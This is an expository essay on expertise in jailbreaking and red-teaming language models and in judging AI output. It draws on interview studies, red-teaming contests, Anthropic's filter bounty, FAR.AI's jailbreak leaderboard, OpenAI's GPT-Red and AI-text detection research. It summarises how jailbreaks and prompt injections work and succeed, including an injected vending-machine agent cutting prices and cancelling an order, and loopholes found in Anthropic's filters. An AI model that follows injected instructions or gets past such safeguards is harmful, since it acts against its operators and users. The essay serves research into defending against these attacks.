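Most of the interviewees did it for fun or out of curiosity. One described falling into a kind of trance for an hour or two while trying something he hadn't planned to. Others were worried about the technology and wanted to show that the companies did not have it under control. A few were paid red-teamers, and one hoped somebody would hire him.

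The motives look different in a wider population. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of about 900 people, in which 28 per cent said they had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. Nearly half of the jailbreakers did it to get specific information, and entertainment and exploring the chatbot's limits were about equally common reasons. On these figures, getting past a chatbot's safeguards once is too common to count as a specialist ability. Expertise would have to mean jailbreaking harder targets or finding methods that other people copy.

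### The alchemist mindset

Inie and colleagues compare people who act on what works, without claiming to explain it, to alchemists. Alchemists learned a good deal about what happens when substances are heated and mixed, although their theories about why were mostly wrong. Some interviewees called prompts spells and models demons. One objected to the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool does. He compared his methods to a pile of powders and potions whose contents he didn't know.

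This man, who had a doctorate, recommended talking about magic as a way to stay honest about how little he understood and to avoid "believing your own hype". This attitude has an advantage over the astrologer's because it separates what a person has seen happen from their explanation of why. An alchemist among the Cumbrian farmers would have predicted the outcome of the bentonite trial without explaining it.

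The most common metaphor in the interviews was the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and back doors to find. This metaphor fits a separate filter, which stands between the user and the model. It is misleading for refusals learned in training, because the same network produces both the refusals and the answers.

Academic researchers have since proposed explanations for jailbreaks. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, a 2026 case study, summarises one that identifies two causes. A model's ability to do a task can conflict with its safety constraints, and its safety training may not extend to areas in which it is highly capable. The study credits this explanation to earlier research on language models, not to jailbreakers. People may exploit either weakness many times without being able to describe it.

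### Screenshots, group chats and collectors

The interviewee with the potions thought the whole scene was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter". They met in group chats, where one person would post something odd and the others would try variations on it, as in improvised comedy. Other people used Reddit, Discord or Slack. Professional red-teamers had an invitation-only Slack for staff of different companies.

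Most of what they found circulated as screenshots. A few people collected these in blog posts or public repositories and added comments. One collector worried that the researchers would give him too much credit, since other people had come up with most of his examples. According to Inie and colleagues, the best-known collections also became a resource for developers, who urgently needed people to help them find weaknesses.

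One public collection, the now unmaintained website JailbreakChat, let visitors vote prompts up or down. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses 188 archived copies of the site, from February to December 2023, to track how the popularity of prompts changed. Votes are a poor substitute for test results, because people may upvote a prompt for being funny or famous, and a prompt may keep its votes after it stops working.

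Most interviewees kept no orderly records. They had notes scattered across several apps or relied on memory, and many said they should do better. One did keep a spreadsheet scoring different models. Without records, people can't work out how often they succeed. One interviewee said that any model can be provoked into misbehaving, and he could not recall his team ever failing. That may well have been true in January 2023, but people easily forget failures they don't write down.

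Even people who count a model's failures can misread the result. One interviewee described users who run the same prompt 100 times, get 12 toxic answers and conclude that the model is 12 per cent toxic. That figure applies only to the one prompt, which they probably chose because it tends to produce toxic answers.

### A professional team starts again

One of the interviewees who worked on a company's red team gave the study's best evidence that outsiders knew something the professionals did not. The team had started with a methodical framework from academic research on attacking machine learning systems. When that worked poorly on language models, the team "went back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for the previous six months.

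Much of the earlier academic work was on programs that classify images. Researchers had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make such a program label almost any picture as an ostrich. These programs output a number, such as the probability that the picture shows an ostrich, so an attacker can measure whether each small change helps. The team member said that they now needed tools for a system that output text. Somebody has to read each answer and judge whether it is harmful, and the people on Twitter had more practice at provoking harmful answers.

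This supports the view that credentialed researchers lacked some of what practised outsiders knew, at least at the end of 2022. The account comes from only one team, but it carries some weight because the speaker was a professional admitting that amateurs had learned this first. The team caught up by looking at what other people had posted and trying things out, which was easier than it would have been for the officials in Cumbria to learn hill farming. If professionals can learn this in a few months, outsiders stay ahead only while they keep finding new things.

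### What survives a model update

Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Developers were blocking methods from week to week even during the interviews, and many of the techniques in the study no longer worked on the most popular models by the time it was published. This was partly because people shared their methods in open posts, which developers could also read.

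Inie and colleagues observe that a specific technique usually becomes outdated before the broader strategy behind it. They also compared their list of strategies with lists that other researchers had since published, and most of the categories overlapped. This is modest evidence that strategies last, because they were judging their own list and the others came only a year or two later.

Experienced people disagreed about how long prompt injection would keep working. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model is processing, such as a web page. One interviewee had heard that the classic version failed against Anthropic's model, and wondered whether the attack had worked only from early to late 2022. Another called the weakness "currently unfixable". The second was closer to the truth. One wording had stopped working, but the underlying problem remained, and in 2023 the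 security organisation OWASP included prompt injection in its list of the main security risks of language models.

A sense of how to search for techniques that work might stay useful longest as models change. One interviewee said much of his work consisted of snap judgements about which techniques would succeed. Inie and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Donald Schön's "reflection-in-action", in which a practitioner treats each case as new and adjusts while working on it. This intuition could plausibly carry over to new models, because someone who has seen many refusals may notice from the wording of the next one whether to persist or try something else. But the researchers interviewed people over only two months and did not follow anyone from one model to its successor, so they could not check whether it did.

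*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of real conversations, reports that jailbreaks did not become more complex over time and are not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in specialised communities. This suggests that jailbreakers don't keep up with developers by building ever more elaborate prompts. They may still be skilled, since even a simple prompt can take skill to find, but it is hard to recognise an expert by reading the prompts.

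### Red-teaming as a job

By 2025 red-teaming had become a regular job, and red-teamers could no longer always choose what to try. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked as red-teamers or in closely related roles. They included company employees, contractors and university researchers. Most were in their twenties, more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming, and none had more than four years.

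Some of them had little room to explore. One worked for a social media platform whose AI system commented on users' posts, and his team checked the comments against an assigned list of keywords. A risk management expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce any of them. People can do this for years and become quick at finding listed words without learning much about failures outside the list.

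Working closely with developers may also narrow what red-teamers try. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that insiders who know how a model was trained look for faults where its training suggests they will be, and become less creative. The risk expert's manager told his team to avoid any strategy already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. The team could easily have checked that assumption by testing a few of the old strategies.

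One contractor's company recruited aggressive "high-quality users" and placed them among its professional red-teamers. He said this was because attacks require large amounts of material, so the company may have wanted the users for their stamina as much as for the insight they had gained from heavy use.

The red-teamers mostly worked by hand, as the interviewees of 2022 had. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red-teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. A few used AI for part of the job, such as producing many versions of a false news item to test a system with.

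Experts from other fields did not always know how people behave with AI. One engineer worked on a therapy chatbot with psychologists, who supplied standard questionnaires. He said the questionnaires themselves were fine, but he learned that users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and many lost patience. His team shortened the questionnaires.

### The strain of the work

A red-teamer testing whether a model will write propaganda for white supremacists may have to pose as one. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. The red-teamer plays the attacker, imagines what harm could follow, records the model's answer and starts again. Unlike content moderators, who see disturbing material that other people have made, red-teamers help to make it.

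Pendse and colleagues cite earlier research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that red-teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and guilt. People who were better at the work felt worse about themselves, and some came to see their success as a sign of something sinister in their own imagination.

Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. In an experiment that Pendse and colleagues describe, participants had to give electric shocks to a virtual character when she answered questions wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

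None of this shows how common lasting harm is. Pendse and colleagues argue largely by comparison with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators, and they note that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. The amateurs of 2022 also mostly enjoyed themselves, but they could stop whenever they liked, unlike someone whose job is to label violent or pornographic output all day.

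Most of the employees Ren and colleagues interviewed had no formal psychological support. One woman said her team had gradually moved the testing of pornographic output from men to women, after men complained of its effects or left. The man who had introduced her to the team had also resigned. When someone like him leaves a team that keeps poor records, the team loses much of what he learned.

Confidentiality agreements make the loss worse. They usually cover the weaknesses red-teamers discover, so a paid red-teamer often can't discuss a finding with outsiders as the people on Twitter did. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers from different companies could at least meet to talk about how the work affects them, which the agreements might not forbid.

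### Which parts are contributory expertise

People who devise a working attack that others adopt have contributed to the activity, so they are contributory experts whether or not they can explain the attack. The professional team turned to Twitter users' methods, which is good evidence that some amateurs had reached that level by the end of 2022.

One interviewee predicted that a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories was open to prompt injection, though he had not tested it. He explained how to somebody else, who tried it and got the site to produce pictures of people having their heads cut off.

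Pasting in a prompt from a public collection does not count as expertise, since anyone can do it on the first try. The people who collect the prompts are harder to classify. The collector who disclaimed credit had made few attacks of his own, but he could analyse other people's in a way that practitioners found useful. His skill is closer to the interactional expertise that Collins acquired among physicists.

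Getting models to misbehave also hadn't led the interviewees to agree on which misbehaviour was worth worrying about. Several thought the offensive language that attracted most press attention was less serious than misinformation or automated hacking, and one said it didn't matter whether a model produced racist text. Others had mainly tested for racial and gender bias.

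## Whether practice makes people better at breaking models

The jailbreakers of 2022 rarely wrote down their failures, so their accounts can't show whether practice made them better. If practice helped, they should beat beginners who put in equal effort, including on new models, and choose attacks that work more often than attacks chosen at random. The evidence on these points comes from different people attacking different models, and some of it is about professionals rather than amateurs.

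### Novices and self-rated experts

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT, through social media and word of mouth, and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They called those who answered 5 or less novices and the others experts, and made sure each group had 46 members. They asked both groups to get GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible.

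Many of the novices succeeded, but the experts more often got detailed answers and more often succeeded several times. Some novices got only refusals. The two groups differed most visibly at the start. Of the 46 novices, 39 typed in the forbidden request unchanged, compared with 11 of the experts, and the model refused every time. About half the novices then made small changes to the request, which also failed. The experts evidently knew that such attempts would fail, but a beginner could learn that from a few refusals.

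The study is weak evidence that the experts were more skilful. People could make as many attempts as they liked. Yu and colleagues scored each person by their best answer and by the sum of all their answers, and both scores tend to rise with the number of attempts. The experts may have done better partly because they made more attempts. The researchers also counted anyone who rated themselves at least 6 out of 10 as an expert.

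Experience may have made the experts less inventive. Forty-one of them imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, often using the same keywords. The novices' prompts were more varied, and some novices came up with a type of jailbreak that was not among the 448 the researchers had collected online. Everyone who used that type got at least one detailed answer. The university researcher in China had a similar complaint about insiders.

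Participants were also unreliable judges of methods they had not tried. In a survey afterwards, they suggested two new strategies and explained why these should work. When Yu and colleagues tested them, one got only refusals and the other failed halfway.

### The winners of public competitions

Public competitions have since provided far more data, on harder targets. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, held one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For a month in March and April 2025, thousands of people attacked 22 models whose names they did not know, trying to produce 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour, such as revealing a secret or misusing a software tool. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.5 per cent.

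The ten leading contestants had 8,955 successes between them, about 14 per cent of the total. That is a lot for ten people among thousands, though others had most of the successes. The scoring probably hid some of the difference between contestants, because Gray Swan ranked them by "unique breaks", which seems to mean that they could score only once for each behaviour on each model. The top five all finished on exactly 924, which is 21 times 44, so they had probably broken nearly everything there was to break.

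Luck alone can't explain 924 successes. Persistence could in principle, but at the average success rate it would take roughly 27,000 attempts, or almost 900 a day for a month. More likely, the leaders succeeded much more often than average, or found attacks that worked on one model and reused them on the others. Knowing how many attempts each person made would show which explanation is right, but Gray Swan's table doesn't include that.

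Reusing attacks works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers' paper, describes a test built from the contest data in which attacks had a success rate of nearly 100 per cent across all the AI agents and policies tested. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or running code.) Once an attack like this has been found and recorded, even people who couldn't find one themselves can use it.

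In a later Gray Swan contest, attacks that had worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. This finding comes from *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models and broke every model at least once. Someone who practises only on easy models may therefore learn little that helps with hard ones.

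Neither set of results follows the same contestants from one competition to the next, so they can't show whether the winners would win again on new models. The closest evidence comes from a team at the UK AI Security Institute. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, team member Xander Davies reported that the team had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though for some models the time this took had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The team's skill had therefore carried over to better-defended models. But its members are full-time specialists, and Davies was not comparing them with beginners.

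### Anthropic's filters

Experienced people did much worse against a defence that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built to stop universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one on what users sent to the model and one on its answers, both trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

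Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people after considering their experience, available time and ethical judgement. They included university professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and keen newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these active participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

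The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail a model without safeguards would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as that model would give, the best participant had answered six questions across all the reports they submitted. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that worked on unfiltered models.

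The filters in this trial were too strict for a real product because they would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, including many harmless requests. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the 183 participants had not attacked that version.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version of its defence, in a challenge with eight levels. Four people passed all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on every level, so a single lucky discovery would be enough to pass them all. Passing eight levels may therefore be no better proof of skill than passing one. To rule out luck, the four would have to succeed again on a different system.

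### Expert-guided and random attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, ran the test that comes closest to separating knowledge from luck. The test, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), began with 67 techniques, most of them taken or adapted from published research, public code, and the forums and chat servers where jailbreakers swap methods. A complete attack combines several of them, and more than 100 million combinations are valid.

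Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques on the leading models of four developers. A program picked 1,000 of the combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 from the same set of techniques, using those that had worked well in the past and leaving out those that seemed likely to fail. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

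Each attack went through up to three rounds in each of the five domains. It had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, then at least half of 24 others, then at least 75 per cent of the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it passed the last round in any domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Guided rate divided by random rate |
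|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The counts alone understate the red-teamer's advantage, because the program made twice as many attempts. When failed attempts are included, a guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

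Timm and colleagues also used the random attacks to check the red-teamer's judgement, and found that the red-teamer knew which techniques worked, at least on these models. The program had chosen most techniques independently of one another, so the researchers could compare attacks that contained a given technique with attacks that did not. The five techniques that the red-teamer favoured most relative to the program all raised the success rate. Five that the red-teamer never used made almost no difference or lowered it.

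Some of that knowledge also applied to a newer model. Two weeks before the main test, Timm and colleagues had run the same kinds of attack on the older Grok 4.3. The guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

There are still good reasons to be cautious about the 385. The red-teamer was compared with a random process, which a beginner who had read a few forum posts might also have beaten. The guided attacks shared many ingredients, so they are not 385 separate discoveries. They also came from one person. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's head, describes that person as an in-house expert. The result therefore reflects what a professional in a research organisation knew, and can't show whether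 outsiders know things that professionals don't.

### What the red-teamer could not do

Timm and colleagues found that the guided attacks did best on the same models and subjects as the random ones. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.93. They concluded that the expert had exploited known weak points more effectively but had not found different ones. The results support this, but the design made any other outcome unlikely, because the expert had to choose from a fixed stock of techniques and spread the 500 attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies.

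The red-teamer also had to specify every attack in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's replies, because these would have cost too much to run at that scale. But the people interviewed in 2022 described such adjustment as a large part of what practised jailbreakers do. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that an expert who could learn from what worked would probably find far more successful attacks.

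This matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If 500 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. An expert free to adapt might do better, or might also fail. On Grok 4.5, random search found a universal jailbreak for about $58, so an attacker with FAR.AI's software would hardly have needed an expert. The red-teamer's knowledge could add anything on only two of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and neither was hard to break without it.

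### GPT-Red

Two weeks before FAR.AI published its results, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer trained mainly for prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain that they started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and had it repeatedly attack a group of other models. Training rewarded GPT-Red for attacks that worked and the defending models for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to produce better attacks to earn a reward.

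People had already automated parts of jailbreaking on a smaller scale. Yu and colleagues took 766 failed prompts from their study of novices and experts and had a program repeatedly rewrite and test each one. It turned 729 of them into prompts that worked, but the target was GPT-3.5, which was much easier to jailbreak than the models of 2026.

OpenAI claims that GPT-Red is better than people, and the company has made one direct comparison. It recreated the arena from a prompt injection contest held in late 2025, probably the one that CAISI described, and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in the contest's scenarios, which were different from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the human contestants in 13 per cent.

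Some of this difference may come from how OpenAI set up the comparison. GPT-Red could test drafts on the target model before submitting an attack. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly equalled the human contestants when it had to submit a single untested attack, and did much better when it could test drafts first. The contestants may also have been able to test their drafts, but the comparison does not control for the number of tries.

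The human figure also seems to be an average over attacks from a large, mixed group of contestants. If the later contest resembled Gray Swan's first one, its best contestants did far better than the average. A more informative test would give GPT-Red and the top five contestants the same number of tries on the same scenarios. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general.

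OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

All these results come from OpenAI, which has said it won't release GPT-Red, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* quotes Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, who called the results very promising. She was commenting on the method and had not checked the figures.

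OpenAI said that GPT-Red had found a type of attack its researchers had never seen, which worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1. After the article appeared, a team with no connection to OpenAI told the magazine that it had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red was first, and has added an acknowledgement of the other team to its paper. The team's work indirectly confirms that the attack was real, and shows that people could find it without GPT-Red.

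### If a machine can learn it

Jailbreakers can have real knowledge of models even if a machine like GPT-Red can break them by trying enough prompts. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but grandmasters still know a lot about chess. Whether a person has knowledge depends on how that person succeeds, and a machine may or may not succeed in the same way.

In FAR.AI's results, the red-teamer's choices did far better than random ones, which counts against a stronger objection to the jailbreakers, that blind search does as well as they do. The random search also relied on human discoveries, since most of the techniques it combined came from researchers and jailbreakers. A program that started from random strings of words would have been a fairer test of what can be done without knowledge.

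GPT-Red also improved with practice rather than searching blindly, and what it learned worked in scenarios it had not trained on. That could happen only if the weaknesses of different models have something in common. This suggests that AI models meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of regularity, at least for prompt injection, which makes it more plausible that people also learn something real when they practise.

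Automation is a more serious threat to the value of this knowledge. If a developer can find the same weaknesses by running a program, it has less reason to consult jailbreakers, however much they know. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues then tried the human contestants' attacks from 2025 on the new model. All of them failed, though one was wrongly marked as a success at first. The attacks had become obsolete within a year, but the people who wrote them may still be able to break the new model, because the test did not give them a chance to write new attacks.

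Few organisations could currently replace people in this way. GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reward-based training of OpenAI's recent flagship models, and its makers told MIT Technology Review that others could not easily copy it. A small company or government agency can test how easily a model breaks with a toolkit like FAR.AI's, which is cheap but limited to attacks fixed in advance. The organisation may still have to hire people for attacks that adapt to the target.

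### What people still find

OpenAI says people can still find attacks that GPT-Red misses. According to MIT Technology Review, GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would have little trouble with. It is also not yet very good at attacks that use images, although Wallace and colleagues present some of its images as highly realistic.

The way OpenAI trained GPT-Red may impose a deeper limit. In the prompt injection tasks, GPT-Red could change only one designated part of what the target model read, such as a single search result or a few files, and it earned no reward for attacks that broke these rules. OpenAI had good reason for this restriction, since a real attacker can't rewrite everything a model sees. But the training also discouraged GPT-Red from looking for weaknesses that its designers had not thought to include.

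The people who attacked Anthropic's filters found two faults of this kind. The first was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output filter had flagged an answer as harmful. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to this error. The second was in the marking scheme, which gave points to long answers that happened to mention the right topics. Many of the best-scoring participants had found this weakness. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers go for the weakest part of a system, which here was the marking rather than the filters.

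A program might have found both faults, but only if someone had first suspected that the marking or the software around the filters could be at fault and set it to look there. The participants did not need such a specific suspicion, because they were free to try whatever might win the money.

OpenAI has begun combining the two approaches by giving GPT-Red an attack a person devised and having it search for all the variations. Ji expects human expertise to remain very important and thinks it would be useful to work out where human testing is needed most.

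## What heavy users get right and wrong

A red-teamer usually finds out within minutes whether an attack has worked, but heavy users' judgements are harder to check. They say that they can recognise AI-written prose, that a model has got worse since last week, that it answers better if they are polite, or that it saves them hours of work. A few come to believe, after long conversations, that a model has become conscious. Researchers and developers have checked several of these claims and found heavy users very good at some judgements and badly wrong about others.

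### Recognising AI-written text

The best result for heavy users comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had a model write a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle. Paid readers judged the articles in batches of 60, half of them AI-written, without seeing the titles. For each article, they said whether AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining why. They got no feedback on which answers were right.

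OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57 per cent of them and wrongly flagged about half of the human articles, which is little better than guessing. Five readers who often used models for writing caught 93 per cent and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent. The two groups were almost equally confident, with average scores of 4.0 and 4.4.

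Only the five frequent users went on to the other four batches. These included articles by a Claude model, articles that a program had paraphrased to hide their origin, and articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to avoid the signs the readers had been looking for. The majority verdict of the five was wrong on one article out of 300.

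| All five batches | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 99.3% | 0% |
| Reader who caught the most | 97.3% | 6% |
| Reader who caught the fewest | 59.3% | 2% |
| Pangram (commercial detector, setting for disguised text) | 99.3% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero (commercial detector) | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars (free detector, more sensitive setting) | 66.7% | 1.3% |

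The comparison slightly favours the readers, because it sets the combined verdict of five people against one program at a time. Four of the five caught more AI articles than GPTZero did, but all five raised more false alarms. The weakest reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author. That worked until o1-pro began to use them, and the reader then missed 25 of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles and all 30 of its disguised ones.

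The readers' reasons suggest they had learned something specific about models. People who didn't use models for writing tended to suspect any fancy word, whereas the frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". One of them noticed that models keep giving the people they invent the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 per cent of the Claude ones. Another checked whether quotations sounded like real speech. Because the five looked for different things, they seldom made the same mistake.

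Russell and colleagues also paid each reader to write down the clues they used, and compiled these into a guidebook. They then asked GPT-4o to judge the articles using the guidebook. It caught 78 per cent of the AI articles overall, but only one of the 30 disguised ones. The readers may have left tacit knowledge out of the guidebook, or GPT-4o may have applied the guidebook poorly, but the results don't show which.

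### How the five readers were chosen

The study's appendix shows that its "experts" were selected for how well they did this, although its title suggests that frequent users in general can. Of the first five people Russell and colleagues hired, one did very well. They then recruited ten similar people, all frequent users of language models with a professional background in writing or editing. Each took a trial of five articles that at least three of the original readers had got wrong. Five of the ten passed by getting at least four right, and four of those five went on to judge at least 90 per cent of the full batch correctly. These four joined the original high scorer as the study's "experts".

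So six of ten experienced people failed. Because the trial was short, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would fail it about once in four attempts, and Russell and colleagues may have turned away some able readers. But frequent use evidently does not guarantee the skill.

The selection also inflates the results for the first batch, because the five were chosen by how well they did on those articles. It can't explain their accuracy on the other 240, which they hadn't seen when they qualified. Their majority vote was wrong only once, on one of those 240. The skill of these five people is therefore well established, but it isn't known how many other heavy users have it.

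The kind of use may matter. The group that did no better than chance had four readers. One used ChatGPT every day, but for work in finance and operations. The other three worked with text for a living but had used models a few times at most. Perhaps people need both an editor's attention and a lot of practice reading AI prose, though four readers are too few to settle this.

Expertise in a subject seems to help people little in recognising AI-written text about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of experiments on recognising AI-written text, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 per cent of AI-written academic passages and 64 per cent of human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI-written advice from advice by experts. The general public does no better. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318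 judgements of news texts and rated human and AI-written texts almost identically. These results are averages, so a few people could still be very good at telling the difference.

### Newer models and newer detectors

The models in the 2025 study are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated it with frequent users and 2026 models. The closest thing to a retest is *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026), in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote introductions to published linguistics papers. A human reader who was not told the source of each introduction identified it correctly 90 per cent of the time. The reader relied almost entirely on the order of the argument, which varied more in the human introductions. This shows that recent models still leave signs a person can recognise,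 at least in this specialised kind of text, but the study did not test whether heavy use teaches people to see them.

Detection software has improved a great deal. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's current detector and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each catch 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Gemini did this without a guidebook, prompted only to judge the text and explain its answer. The research team included all three researchers from the 2025 study and one from Pangram.

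Detectors still miss some kinds of AI text. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Pangram flagged at most a quarter of mathematical passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The research organisation Epoch AI found that three popular detectors missed up to one in five AI texts that imitated a particular author, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. People who know that author well might do better, but Epoch AI tested only software.

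For ordinary prose, an editor now has little reason to hire five readers. Russell and colleagues paid each of theirs $2 an article, so a majority verdict cost $10. Desai and colleagues put the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a thousand documents at $27, or less than three cents each. As with automated red-teaming, people may be as skilled as ever, but their skill may be worth less to an employer.

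### When users say a model has got worse

Heavy users also claim to notice when a model's quality drops. Twice in eight months, Anthropic confirmed that they were right and that its own tests had missed the problem.

In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company could not at first tell these reports from the usual run of complaints. By late August they had become so frequent and persistent that it opened an investigation, which found three faults:

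- From 5 August, some requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with room for much longer conversations.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- Also on 25 August, new code exposed a hidden fault that sometimes removed the likeliest next word from the model's options.

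Anthropic first disclosed two of the faults in a brief notice, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded on 9 September. The company said that a problem had affected "a small percentage" of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. In its fuller report, eight days later, it said that the share of Sonnet 4 requests misdirected was 0.8 per cent at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

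A fault that affects few requests can still reach many heavy users, because each of them sends so many requests. Once the system had sent someone's message to the wrong server, it tended to send their next messages there too. Some people therefore kept getting poor responses while others noticed nothing, and both groups described their experience accurately.

Anthropic gave several reasons why its tests had missed the faults. Claude often recovers from a single slip, so its test scores hardly moved. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. But the users had not worked out the causes either. Anthropic said that bugs alone were responsible and that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand. Outsiders can't check this, but Anthropic had little reason to invent three embarrassing faults.

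Much the same happened in spring 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in its products. On 4 March the company had reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug instead caused the change to delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude repeated itself and lost track of why it had done things. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse.

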